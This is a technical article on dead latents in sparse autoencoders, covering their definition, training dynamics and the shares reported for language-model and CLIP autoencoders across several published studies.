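# Dead latents in sparse autoencoders trained on language, vision-language and protein models

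## Sparse autoencoders and the definition of a dead latent

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, to break those signals into parts that people can understand. The larger network, called the subject model, may be a language model such as GPT-2, an image model or a model of protein sequences. The autoencoder has a wide hidden layer whose units are called latents (many papers say "features"), and only a few latents should be active on any one input. Some latents, called dead latents, are not active on any input. Their share in a trained autoencoder ranges from almost none to more than 90%.

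Sparse autoencoders are trained on a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes an activation vector x of d numbers for every token. In GPT-2 small, d is 768. Many autoencoders take their input from the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its output to it. Others take the output of one component, such as the MLP block, which is the feed-forward part of a layer. Image models typically produce one vector per image patch and protein models one per amino acid, and the same method applies to these vectors without changes.

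The d numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. To separate these concepts, an autoencoder needs more latents than the layer has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

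### The encoder, the decoder and the biases

With n for the number of latents (the width), the autoencoder computes

$$z_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(z_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The autoencoder first subtracts a bias vector b from the activation x. The encoder then computes a pre-activation for each latent i, w_i · (x − b) + b_enc,i, where w_i is the i-th row of the encoder matrix and is called the latent's encoder direction. The pre-activation is large when x − b points along w_i. The sparsity function σ sets most of the n pre-activations to zero, and its outputs are the latent values z_i. Each latent also has a decoder direction d_i, which is a column of W_dec, and the reconstruction x̂ is b plus the sum of the z_i d_i. Training adjusts all of these parameters by gradient descent to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖²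 small.

Papers handle the biases slightly differently. Bricken and colleagues subtract b before encoding and add the same b back after decoding, as above, which is equivalent to shifting all the data by a fixed vector. Other papers write the encoder without the subtraction, or drop b_enc. The difference matters because b is one of the few parameters that can still change a dead latent's pre-activation.

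### Four sparsity rules

The recipe in Bricken and colleagues sets σ to ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The L1 term is the sum of the latents' values. It stands in for L0, the number of nonzero latents, which is the quantity to be kept low. A slight change in a weight usually leaves that number unchanged, so the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. L1 has a usable gradient, but it also causes shrinkage, meaning that it pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in the OpenAI study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active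 latents in trained autoencoders and re-optimising only the values. In ReLU autoencoders, the values rose on average. The L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the latents any sparser, because halving every latent's value and doubling the decoder directions halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the decoder directions at unit length prevents this.

TopK removes the penalty, so the loss is the squared error alone. On each input, the autoencoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k by construction. Gao and colleagues, who introduced the rule to work on large language models, found no shrinkage when they repeated their test on TopK autoencoders. Their code also applies a ReLU, but this rarely changes the result because, for reasonable values of k, the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

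A fixed k gives a simple input as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the B × k largest values across a batch of B inputs, so the number of latents can vary between inputs. One of the paper's autoencoders used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, the method switches to a fixed threshold so that an input's result does not depend on the rest of its batch. Bussmann et al. estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over a number of batches. A count of dead latents on held-out data therefore uses a slightly different activation rule from a count made during training.

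Finally, JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold θ_i. A pre-activation above θ_i passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on L0. Because the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, they substitute an artificial slope (a "pseudo-derivative") inside a narrow window around the threshold. In their experiments the window is 0.001 wide, on activations first scaled to a mean square of 1. Only inputs whose pre-activation falls inside the window contribute to the gradient for θ_i.

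### Why a latent that never fires gets no update

Write r = x − x̂ for the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Differentiating the squared error with respect to the two directions of latent i gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\, z_i\, r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot r)\;\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\;(x - b).$$

The symbol **1**[z_i > 0] equals 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. It appears because the sparsity rule keeps an inactive latent at zero under small changes to its pre-activation. Both gradients are therefore zero on any input where z_i = 0, as is the gradient for b_enc,i. The L1 penalty does not help because it also contributes a gradient only where z_i is positive.

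The factor d_i · r is worth a second look. It measures how much the latent would improve the reconstruction if it were on. It may be large, meaning that the latent's decoder direction is just what the reconstruction lacks, and the update is still zero. (An optimiser with momentum may keep nudging the weights for a while on the memory of earlier gradients, but no new information arrives.)

JumpReLU has one more parameter per latent that might come to the rescue, the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of the expected loss with respect to it:

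$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_{\text{pre},i} = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here I_i is the reconstruction error that the latent removes when its pre-activation is at the threshold, λ is the penalty for each additional active latent, and p_i(θ_i) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at the threshold. If a latent's pre-activations never come near θ_i, this density is zero, so the threshold does not change.

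A latent that is inactive on every input therefore cannot become active through updates to its own weights under any of the four rules, unless someone adds a loss term for that purpose or resets those weights. Changes to other parameters can still make it active. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) point to the shared bias b and the weights of the live latents. Which of these helps depends on why the latent is inactive, and in a TopK autoencoder there are two possible causes.

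A latent is *dead by ReLU* when its pre-activation is negative on every input, for example ranging from −9 to −2. It can fire only if its own pre-activation rises, regardless of changes in the other latents. A latent is *dead by TopK* when its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the k largest. For example, it might range from −1 to 0.8 while at least k other latents exceed 1 on every input. This latent would fire in a plain ReLU autoencoder, and it will fire in the TopK autoencoder once enough of the others drop below it. Similarly, a JumpReLU latent can be dead because its pre-activation is sometimes positive but always below its learned threshold. A percentage of dead latents alone does not distinguish the two kinds.

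### How long a silence counts as death

Nobody can confirm that a latent never activates, because that would require checking every possible input. In practice, researchers call a latent dead if it doesn't activate over a chosen window of inputs, or if its firing rate falls below a chosen minimum.

The windows vary widely. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that had not fired in 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. Gao and colleagues set the limit at 10 million tokens, following later work at Anthropic. Simon and colleagues used 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 held-out examples afterwards. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a study of a model that generates molecules, counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in the preceding epoch (one pass through the training data), so its window grows with the dataset.

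Two other groups define dead latents by firing rate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a latent dead if it fires on fewer than one token in 10 million. They measured firing on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 10.2 million tokens in total, so a latent could fire once in the sample and still count as dead. Barez and colleagues suggest 0.01%, or one token in 10,000, as an example cut-off and say it should be adapted to the case.

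If a latent fires on average once in 20 million tokens and its firings are independent, the chance that it stays silent through N tokens is about e^(−N/20,000,000). The resulting classifications are as follows.

| Source | Dead means | Expected firings in the sample | Chance that this latent counts as dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | silent for about 102 million vectors | 5.1 | 0.6% |
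| Gao and colleagues | silent for 10 million tokens | 0.5 | 61% |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | under 1 in 10 million, over 10.2 million tokens | 0.5 | 91% |
| Simon and colleagues, in training | silent for 256,000 examples | 0.013 | 98.7% |
| Simon and colleagues, after training | silent for 100,000 examples | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Barez and colleagues | rate under 0.01% | depends on the sample | near certain |

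The same latent, with the same weights, is almost certainly alive by the first definition, could be either by the second (though not with equal probability), and is almost certainly dead by the last three. A latent that fires more often shows how the rate cut-off of 0.01% differs from the other definitions. If it fires once in 50,000 tokens, it will probably fire even in a sample of 100,000 (the chance that it doesn't is about 14%), but its rate is only a fifth of the cut-off.

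Assuming that a latent fires independently on each token makes short windows look more reliable than they are, because firings cluster in text. A latent for an obscure topic may fire thirty times in one document and then not again for millions of tokens, so it is more likely to miss a given window than a latent that fires independently at the same average rate. The number of documents in the window also matters, since 100,000 tokens could come from fewer than a hundred long passages or several hundred short ones. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled them together for training, which spreads the clusters out.

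Simon and colleagues justify their short window with a plot showing that the share of dead latents levels off near 100,000 held-out examples in language, vision and biological models. Their standard autoencoder for real models has 8,192 latents with k = 64, so 100,000 examples produce 6.4 million firings, an average of about 780 per latent. Few latents are likely to fall in the grey zone in an autoencoder of that size, but many will in a much wider one.

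A threshold applied during training also determines which latents a revival method acts on. A latent flagged and revived early may never appear in the final count of dead latents.

### Rarely firing latents and dense latents

Bricken and colleagues computed each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it is nonzero, and plotted the densities on a logarithmic scale. Many of the plots had two humps. In one typical run, the first was near one token in 100,000 and the second, which they named the "ultralow density cluster", was near one in 10 million. By their informal account, almost all the latents in the first hump were interpretable and almost none in the second were. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire about ten times in the 102-million-token window they used to count dead latents, so it is not counted as dead, although they describe such latents as de facto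 dead.

The two definitions can give very different counts for the same autoencoder. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated Bricken and colleagues' work on another one-layer language model. In a comment published with their paper, he reports finding no dead latents, though more than half of his latents fired on less than 0.01% of tokens. His autoencoder therefore has 0% dead latents by a silence window and over 50% by the review's example cut-off.

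Some latents that rarely fire represent rare features of the data, and a low firing rate alone does not distinguish them from meaningless ones. The safest way to report dead latents is to publish the full distribution of firing rates alongside the percentage, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

At the other end of that distribution are dense latents, usually defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, though some fire on half or more. They are alive by every definition above, but they can be about as hard to interpret as dead latents, which raised the suspicion that they too are artifacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what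 remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream itself, at least in that layer. In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06%, or under 80 latents, fired on more than 10% of tokens. Even a few can matter in a TopK autoencoder, where a latent that is always active takes one of the k places on every input.

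### Capacity, and when percentages compare

Dead latents reduce the usable size of the dictionary, the set of decoder directions from which the autoencoder builds its reconstructions. Simon and colleagues give the example of a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead, which leaves 9,600 usable. For activations with 768 dimensions, this reduces the expansion factor from about 42 to 12.5. The live latents then have to represent what the dead ones would have, and Simon and colleagues warn that several concepts may end up sharing a latent, which is the superposition that the autoencoder was supposed to undo. The 9,600 is also an upper limit, since a latent counts as alive even if it fires only once in the test set.

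The same percentage of dead latents leaves more live latents in a wider autoencoder. If half the latents are dead in an autoencoder with 131,072, it still has 65,536 live ones, eight times the total number in an autoencoder with 8,192.

In a wide autoencoder, some definitions can force a high share of latents to count as dead. Suppose a TopK autoencoder has k = 32 and 16 million latents, the largest size that Gao and colleagues trained. Over 100,000 examples it produces 3.2 million firings. Even if no latent fired twice, 12.8 million would stay silent, so at least 80% would count as dead however well the training had gone. In general, the dead share is at least 1 − Nk/n for n latents and a window of N examples. With the cut-off of 0.01%, the share is at least 98%, because the firing rates of all latents add up to k and so at most 32 / 0.0001 = 320,000 latents can reach the cut-off. A window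 of 10 million tokens avoids this problem because it gives each latent 20 firings on average.

The choice of data can affect the percentage of dead latents as much as the way it is calculated. A latent that responds only to Korean text is dead on an English test set, and one that responds only to a rare protein family is dead on a sample without that family. Percentages from different papers are comparable only when the window, data and width match, and the data never match exactly across subject models from different fields. A difference between 5% and 90% will usually remain under another definition, provided that the window is long enough for the width, but a difference between 5% and 15% may be due entirely to the definitions used.

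## Dead latents reported in large language models

For autoencoders trained on the residual stream of language models, the published share of latents that are dead ranges from under 0.02% to 65%, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% when they trained without safeguards against dead latents. The low and high figures often come from the same kind of model, and sometimes from the same layer of the same model.

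### Anthropic's one-layer model and the April 2024 recipe

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues counted the dead latents in the autoencoder they studied most closely. It had 4,096 latents and took its input from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. They trained it with their ReLU and L1 recipe on 8 billion activation vectors. They found 168 dead latents (4.1%), which fired on none of 100 million examples. Another 292 (7.1%) belonged to the ultralow density cluster, which here means that they fired on fewer than one example in a million. The team excluded both groups, 11% of the dictionary, from its later analyses.

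The 4% is also the share of latents still dead after attempts to revive them during training. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had stopped firing and reset their encoder weights to match inputs the autoencoder represented badly, a procedure they call resampling.

Six months later, Anthropic had a recipe that did not need resampling. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from April of that year, put the dead share at the end of training below 1%, counting a latent as dead if it did not activate for 10 million samples. The recipe also did without ghost gradients, an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a training signal. It still used ReLU and an L1 penalty, but several things around them had changed:

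- The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so at first each latent responds to the same direction that it writes into the reconstruction.
- The penalty coefficient λ starts at zero and rises to its final value over the first 5% of training. At the very beginning, nothing in the loss pushes latents towards silence.
- The decoder directions can have any length, and the penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction. This closes the same loophole as fixing the directions at unit length.
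- The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of training.

The team thought the new penalty was the most important change, but judged this by the loss, not the number of dead latents. It had not tested every choice separately, so it is unclear which ones kept the latents alive. More data was not the reason, because the default budget of 200,000 steps of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors comes to at most 0.8 billion vectors, about a tenth of what Bricken and colleagues used.

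Anthropic gave the figure of under 1% for the recipe as a whole, not for a particular autoencoder. The example runs in the same notes have 131,072 latents and use one-layer and four-layer transformers. The team had also trained autoencoders with several million latents "without issues", whereas the 2023 setup had often produced many dead latents at large widths. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI provide some support. They used the new penalty and the gradual increase in λ for the ReLU autoencoders they trained on GPT-4 as a baseline, and report that their baselines generally had few dead latents, about as few as their TopK autoencoders or fewer.

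### Claude 3 Sonnet at three widths

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) used the April recipe to train three autoencoders on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of undisclosed size. Latents counted as dead if they did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. At the end of training, about 2% of the latents were dead in the autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents, 35% in the one with 4,194,304 and 65% in the one with 33,554,432. All three autoencoders had the same L1 coefficient, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

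The wider autoencoders still had more live latents, with about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 12 million from narrowest to widest. But the returns fell as width increased, and the largest autoencoder had 29 million more latents than the middle one, with only 9 million more live ones.

The 35% figure is hard to reconcile with the April notes, which reported under 1% dead latents and no problems at several million latents. The recipe was the same or nearly the same, but the subject model changed from small research transformers to a production model, and the amount of training relative to the width may have changed too. The notes also measured problems mainly by the loss, which can keep falling while the share of dead latents rises.

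Some of the 65% of latents counted as dead in the widest autoencoder may be useful latents that fire too rarely to show up in a 10-million-token sample. Templeton and colleagues used the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to test how common a concept has to be before an autoencoder is likely to have a latent for it. The frequency at which the chance passed 50% was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which for the widest autoencoder is about one mention in 12 million tokens. If its firings are independent, a latent that fires this rarely has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. For the middle autoencoder, the corresponding frequency is about one in 2.7 million, and the sample would miss such a latent only 2% of the time. The increase in the share of dead latents from 2% in the narrowest autoencoder to 35% in the middle one therefore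 needs another explanation.

A shortage of things to represent is not a good one either. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the widest autoencoder. It had about 22 million dead latents at the time. (A missing latent does not prove that the information is missing from the reconstruction, since several broader latents can represent a borough together.)

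When reporting the dead shares, Templeton and colleagues say only that they expect better training procedures to reduce them. Their remarks on training data suggest that the wider autoencoders may have had too little data. They note that if an autoencoder has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn a latent for it, the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of latents. Their training data probably did not grow that fast. They chose the number of steps for the widest autoencoder to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. By that standard, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so wider autoencoders sized this way get less data per latent. This fits the rising dead share, but the three figures cannot confirm it because none shows what more data would have done at the same width.

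### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues found that only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead by the same definition. About 15 million were live, more than in the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder with twice the width. They used TopK and trained on 40 billion tokens, taking activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4.

The 7% cannot be credited to TopK alone. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder, as Anthropic did, but they also used AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. AuxK typically acts on latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, the same threshold used to count dead latents for the 7%, so training directly aimed to lower the reported figure. A latent that fires once in 9 million tokens counts as live by this measure, whether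 or not it represents anything. The subject model, layer and training data also differed from Anthropic's.

The GPT-4 result is evidence that wide autoencoders can keep most of their latents alive. It also shows that this does not require a large amount of data per latent. The run used about 2,500 tokens per latent, while the one-layer study used nearly 2 million and ended with 4% of its latents dead.

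Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens an autoencoder needs before its loss stops improving. On GPT-4 models, the number grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the width. Doubling the width takes about 57% more tokens, and at a fixed k the average latent fires about 22% fewer times over the whole of training. This growth is slower than the proportional rule that Templeton and colleagues considered. Gao and colleagues note that it cannot continue forever, because the number of tokens on which each latent gets a gradient would approach zero. A token budget that is enough for the loss may also be too small to keep every latent alive. Limited computing power kept them from training the 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence, so the 7% of its latents reported dead were counted before training had converged.

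### Public suites of autoencoders

Most researchers use suites that others have released rather than train autoencoders on this scale themselves. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents a suite of 256 TopK autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The suite has four types of autoencoder for each of the model's 32 layers, each in two widths, about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, with k set to 50. He, Shu and colleagues used no auxiliary loss because, they write, dead latents were "rarely an issue".

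The number they give is a target for training, not a measurement of the suite. In their experience, a satisfactory autoencoder has around 10% of its latents silent over 100,000 tokens, and larger ones may have a higher share. They say this 10% includes latents that fire very rarely as well as failures of training. Because 100,000 tokens is a short window, the share silent over 10 million tokens could be far below 10%.

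He and colleagues also found that when they held k at 50 from the start, some latents did not fire until halfway through training. They fixed this by starting with k equal to the activation dimension, 4,096, and reducing it to 50 over the first 10% of training. They compare this to the gradual increase in λ in Anthropic's recipe. In both cases many latents can be active early, so many receive gradients before competition between them becomes severe.

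Google DeepMind has released two suites of autoencoders for its Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds skip-transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. The abstract of *Gemma Scope* mentions standard metrics for every autoencoder but doesn't give the share of dead latents.

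Comparisons of autoencoder suites also tend to omit the share of dead latents. He et al. compare their suite with the Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2 autoencoders by subject model, training data, layer, width and sparsity rule. Their table has no row for dead latents, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had published the numbers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) lists six pairs of public autoencoders for Pythia, a family of small open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Its tables give width, k, training budget and reconstruction error, but not the share of dead latents.

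An autoencoder with no reported figure for dead latents may still have many, because the usual measures of quality do not reveal them. Templeton and colleagues achieved lower losses with their larger Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders than with their smaller ones, even though 65% of the latents in the widest were dead. Anyone can count the dead latents in a public suite by running the autoencoder on a sample of text that is large enough for its width.

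### Near-zero results on small models

Li also trained new autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, with eight versions each for layers 3 and 4. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and used a TopK rule with k = 32. Li trained them on 200 million activations, after subtracting the average activation and rescaling. Li counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in the last 10 million activations. At the checkpoints Li recorded, no autoencoder had more than 3 dead latents (0.02%).

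The window of 10 million activations is long for this width. The average latent fires almost 20,000 times in it, so very few latents can have been counted as dead by chance. Training included an auxiliary loss for dead latents, modelled on AuxK, which switched on only when at least one of the eight autoencoders for a layer had a dead latent. It was off at the first 12 of 14 checkpoints, which run up to 51 million activations. This suggests that the loss was rarely needed, but any checkpoint in the first 10 million activations shows zero dead latents automatically, because no latent could count as dead yet. Latents may also have died and recovered between checkpoints.

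Other training methods have left many more dead latents in models of about this size. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of latents are dead in standard ReLU autoencoders with about 4,000 latents. The paper tests a method that restricts how the autoencoder's weights can change during training, to prevent latents from dying. The method brought the dead share close to zero on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. It also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents on the Gemma layer. Because the subject models and layers stayed the same, the difference must come from the training. The 20% is also five times the share Bricken and colleagues had at the same width with resampling, although they used a different subject model.

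### Width, sparsity and layer

Several of these groups used the same window of 10 million tokens or activations, so differing definitions cannot explain why their results differ. The table lists those with a stated width, from narrowest to widest.

| Source | Subject model | Width | Rule | Help for dead latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | TopK | auxiliary loss when needed | at most 0.02% | at least 16,381 |
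| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | ReLU with L1 | none in the recipe | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | ReLU with L1 | none in the recipe | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | TopK | AuxK | 7% | 15 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | ReLU with L1 | none in the recipe | 65% | 12 million |

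Among the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, the share of dead latents rises steeply with width. Gao and colleagues also report that a growing proportion of latents stops firing in larger autoencoders. But this pattern doesn't always hold across research groups. The GPT-4 autoencoder is four times as wide as one of the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders but has a fifth of its share of dead latents.

Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, the subject model of *Llama Scope*, separate width from two other influences. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) gives dead shares for several layers, at three widths and several values of L0. These are some of the results for the residual stream:

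| Layer | L0 | Smallest width | Middle width | Largest width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | 1.6% | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| 15 | 32 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| 15 | 128 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| 23 | 128 | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.08% |

The share of dead latents increases with width in four of the five rows. At layer 23 it falls slightly, but all three values are so small that the direction hardly matters. Greater width seems to make an existing problem worse, but a wider autoencoder can still have almost no dead latents where almost none die at smaller widths.

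The number of active latents has an effect at least as large. At layer 15, raising L0 from 32 to 128 cuts the dead share at the smallest width from 27% to under 2%. Four times as many latents fire on each token and so receive a gradient. The largest autoencoder at L0 = 128 has a lower dead share than the smallest one at L0 = 32. A low dead share is therefore easier to reach with a less sparse autoencoder. The Claude 3 Sonnet series had up to 300 active latents, so an unusually strict sparsity limit does not explain its 65% dead share.

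The dead share also varies by layer. With L0 at 32 and the smallest width, layer 15 has 17 times the dead share of layer 7. (The attention outputs of the same model have far higher shares, up to 94%.) The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each come from a single layer, so they may not hold for other layers.

*Llama Scope* also covers layer 15, with a k of 50, between these two L0 values, and considers dead latents a rare problem. It does not report the share of dead latents at that layer under a comparable definition, so the size of the disagreement is hard to judge. Its gradual reduction of k may explain part of the disagreement.

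The contrast is sharper for GPT-2 small, where Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without safeguards and almost none were dead by the end of training with AuxK. Simon and colleagues used one TopK recipe and a range of learning rates to train an autoencoder with no dead latents for every language model they tried. A high share of dead latents is therefore weak evidence about the language model itself until someone has tried other ways of training the autoencoder.

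## Dead latents reported in vision and vision-language models

The published share of dead latents in autoencoders trained on CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, ranges from 0% to more than 97%. Both extremes come from one suite in which every autoencoder has 49,152 latents, so width does not explain the range. Much of the variation depends on which of CLIP's vectors the autoencoder reconstructs.

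### Patches, CLS tokens and a shared space

The CLIP versions discussed here process images with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, much as a language model turns each token into one. It also adds a vector that belongs to no patch, called the CLS token. This token starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches layer by layer. CLIP computes the image's final embedding from this token. A second network computes an embedding of a caption. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together, so a photo of a dog can be compared directly with the words "a photo of a dog". SigLIP is a later model of the same kind. Models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL instead feed the patch vectors of an image encoder into a language model, which can then answer questions about the image.

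An autoencoder gets far fewer CLS vectors than patch vectors. ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP produces 49 patch vectors and one CLS vector per image, which gives about 63 million patch vectors and 1.28 million CLS vectors. The CLS vectors therefore can't fill the window of 10 million used in several language-model studies unless the images are repeated.

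Patches also differ from one another. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) studies outlier tokens, a small number of patch vectors with unusually large norms that seem to carry information about the whole image. Shifting the crop of a photograph by one patch changed where the outliers appeared, although the pixels in the overlapping region were the same. The paper's BatchTopK autoencoders were trained on four randomly chosen patches per image, with an auxiliary loss for dead latents. A latent that fires only on outliers gets few examples under this sampling, and a small test sample could easily miss it.

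### CLIP layer by layer

The suite with both the highest and lowest percentages of dead latents comes from *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software toolkit for interpreting vision models. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream after each of the 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, for one pass through ImageNet. Some autoencoders were trained on only CLS tokens, some on only patch tokens and some on both. They initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and used ghost gradients to prevent dead latents. The table gives the percentage of latents that were dead.

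| Layer | CLS only, ReLU | CLS only, TopK (k = 64) | Patches only, ReLU | Both, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7 | 53.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 97.2 | 95.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 84.3 | 93.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 7 | 48.3 | 34.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
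| 11 | under 0.01 | 2.0 | 44.3 | 0.01 |

For CLS tokens, the share of dead latents falls from over 90% in the early layers to a few percent or less in the last layers, under both sparsity rules. Joseph and colleagues explain this by how the CLS token gradually accumulates information about the whole image. In the first layers it barely differs from one image to the next, so there is little for 49,152 latents to represent.

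The sparsity penalty is not the reason. Joseph and colleagues chose the L1 coefficient separately for each layer, but it happens to be the same, 10⁻⁸, for the CLS-only autoencoders at layers 3, 6 and 11. Their dead shares are 95.5%, 70.5% and under 0.01%. The width and the number of images are also the same, which makes this fairly strong evidence that the activations themselves matter. (The learning rate may have differed, since the team tried a wide range.)

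Longer training would make the evidence stronger. If the batch size of 4,096 is measured in vectors, one pass through the CLS tokens of ImageNet takes only 313 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 200. This was enough to keep nearly all latents alive in the last layers, but the early layers may need more updates.

The few latents that survive in the early layers fire often. At layer 2, about 1,250 latents in the ReLU autoencoder are alive, and 712 of them are active on the average image. The average live latent therefore fires on more than half of all images, which makes it dense by the usual definition. At layer 11, nearly all 49,152 latents are alive, but only 386 are active at a time.

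Joseph and colleagues see the opposite trend for patches, with fewer latents staying alive in deeper layers as information moves to the CLS token. Their numbers fit this poorly, since the dead share is highest at layer 1 and layer 10 has no dead latents. The autoencoders trained on both kinds of token, in the last column, are a bigger problem for the idea. Patches make up 49 of the 50 vectors each image contributes to their training data, so the data are almost the same as for the patch-only autoencoders. But at layer 11, 0.01% of their latents are dead, compared with 44.3% for the patch-only autoencoder. Something else in the training must account for most of that gap. Too strong an L1 penalty cannot be the cause, because the L1 coefficient was about 33 times lower in the patch-only autoencoder. The learning rate is a likelier cause.

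The autoencoders with near-zero dead shares are also less sparse. A related paper, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), reports 300 to 700 active latents per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in public autoencoders for GPT-2. The *Prisma* autoencoders trained on both kinds of token average over 1,000 active latents in most layers. Dead shares tend to be much lower when more latents are active, as the Llama-3.1-8B measurements showed, so the 0% on CLIP patches is not directly comparable with the figures for sparser language-model autoencoders.

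### CLIP's final embedding

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on CLIP's whole-image embeddings, using no method to revive dead latents. The images came from CC3M, a set of about 3 million captioned pictures from the web. Their Matryoshka autoencoder runs TopK on the same input with k doubling from 64 until it reaches the full width, and adds up the reconstruction errors.

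This design should prevent TopK from causing dead latents. When k equals the width, TopK removes nothing, so every latent with a positive pre-activation gets a gradient.

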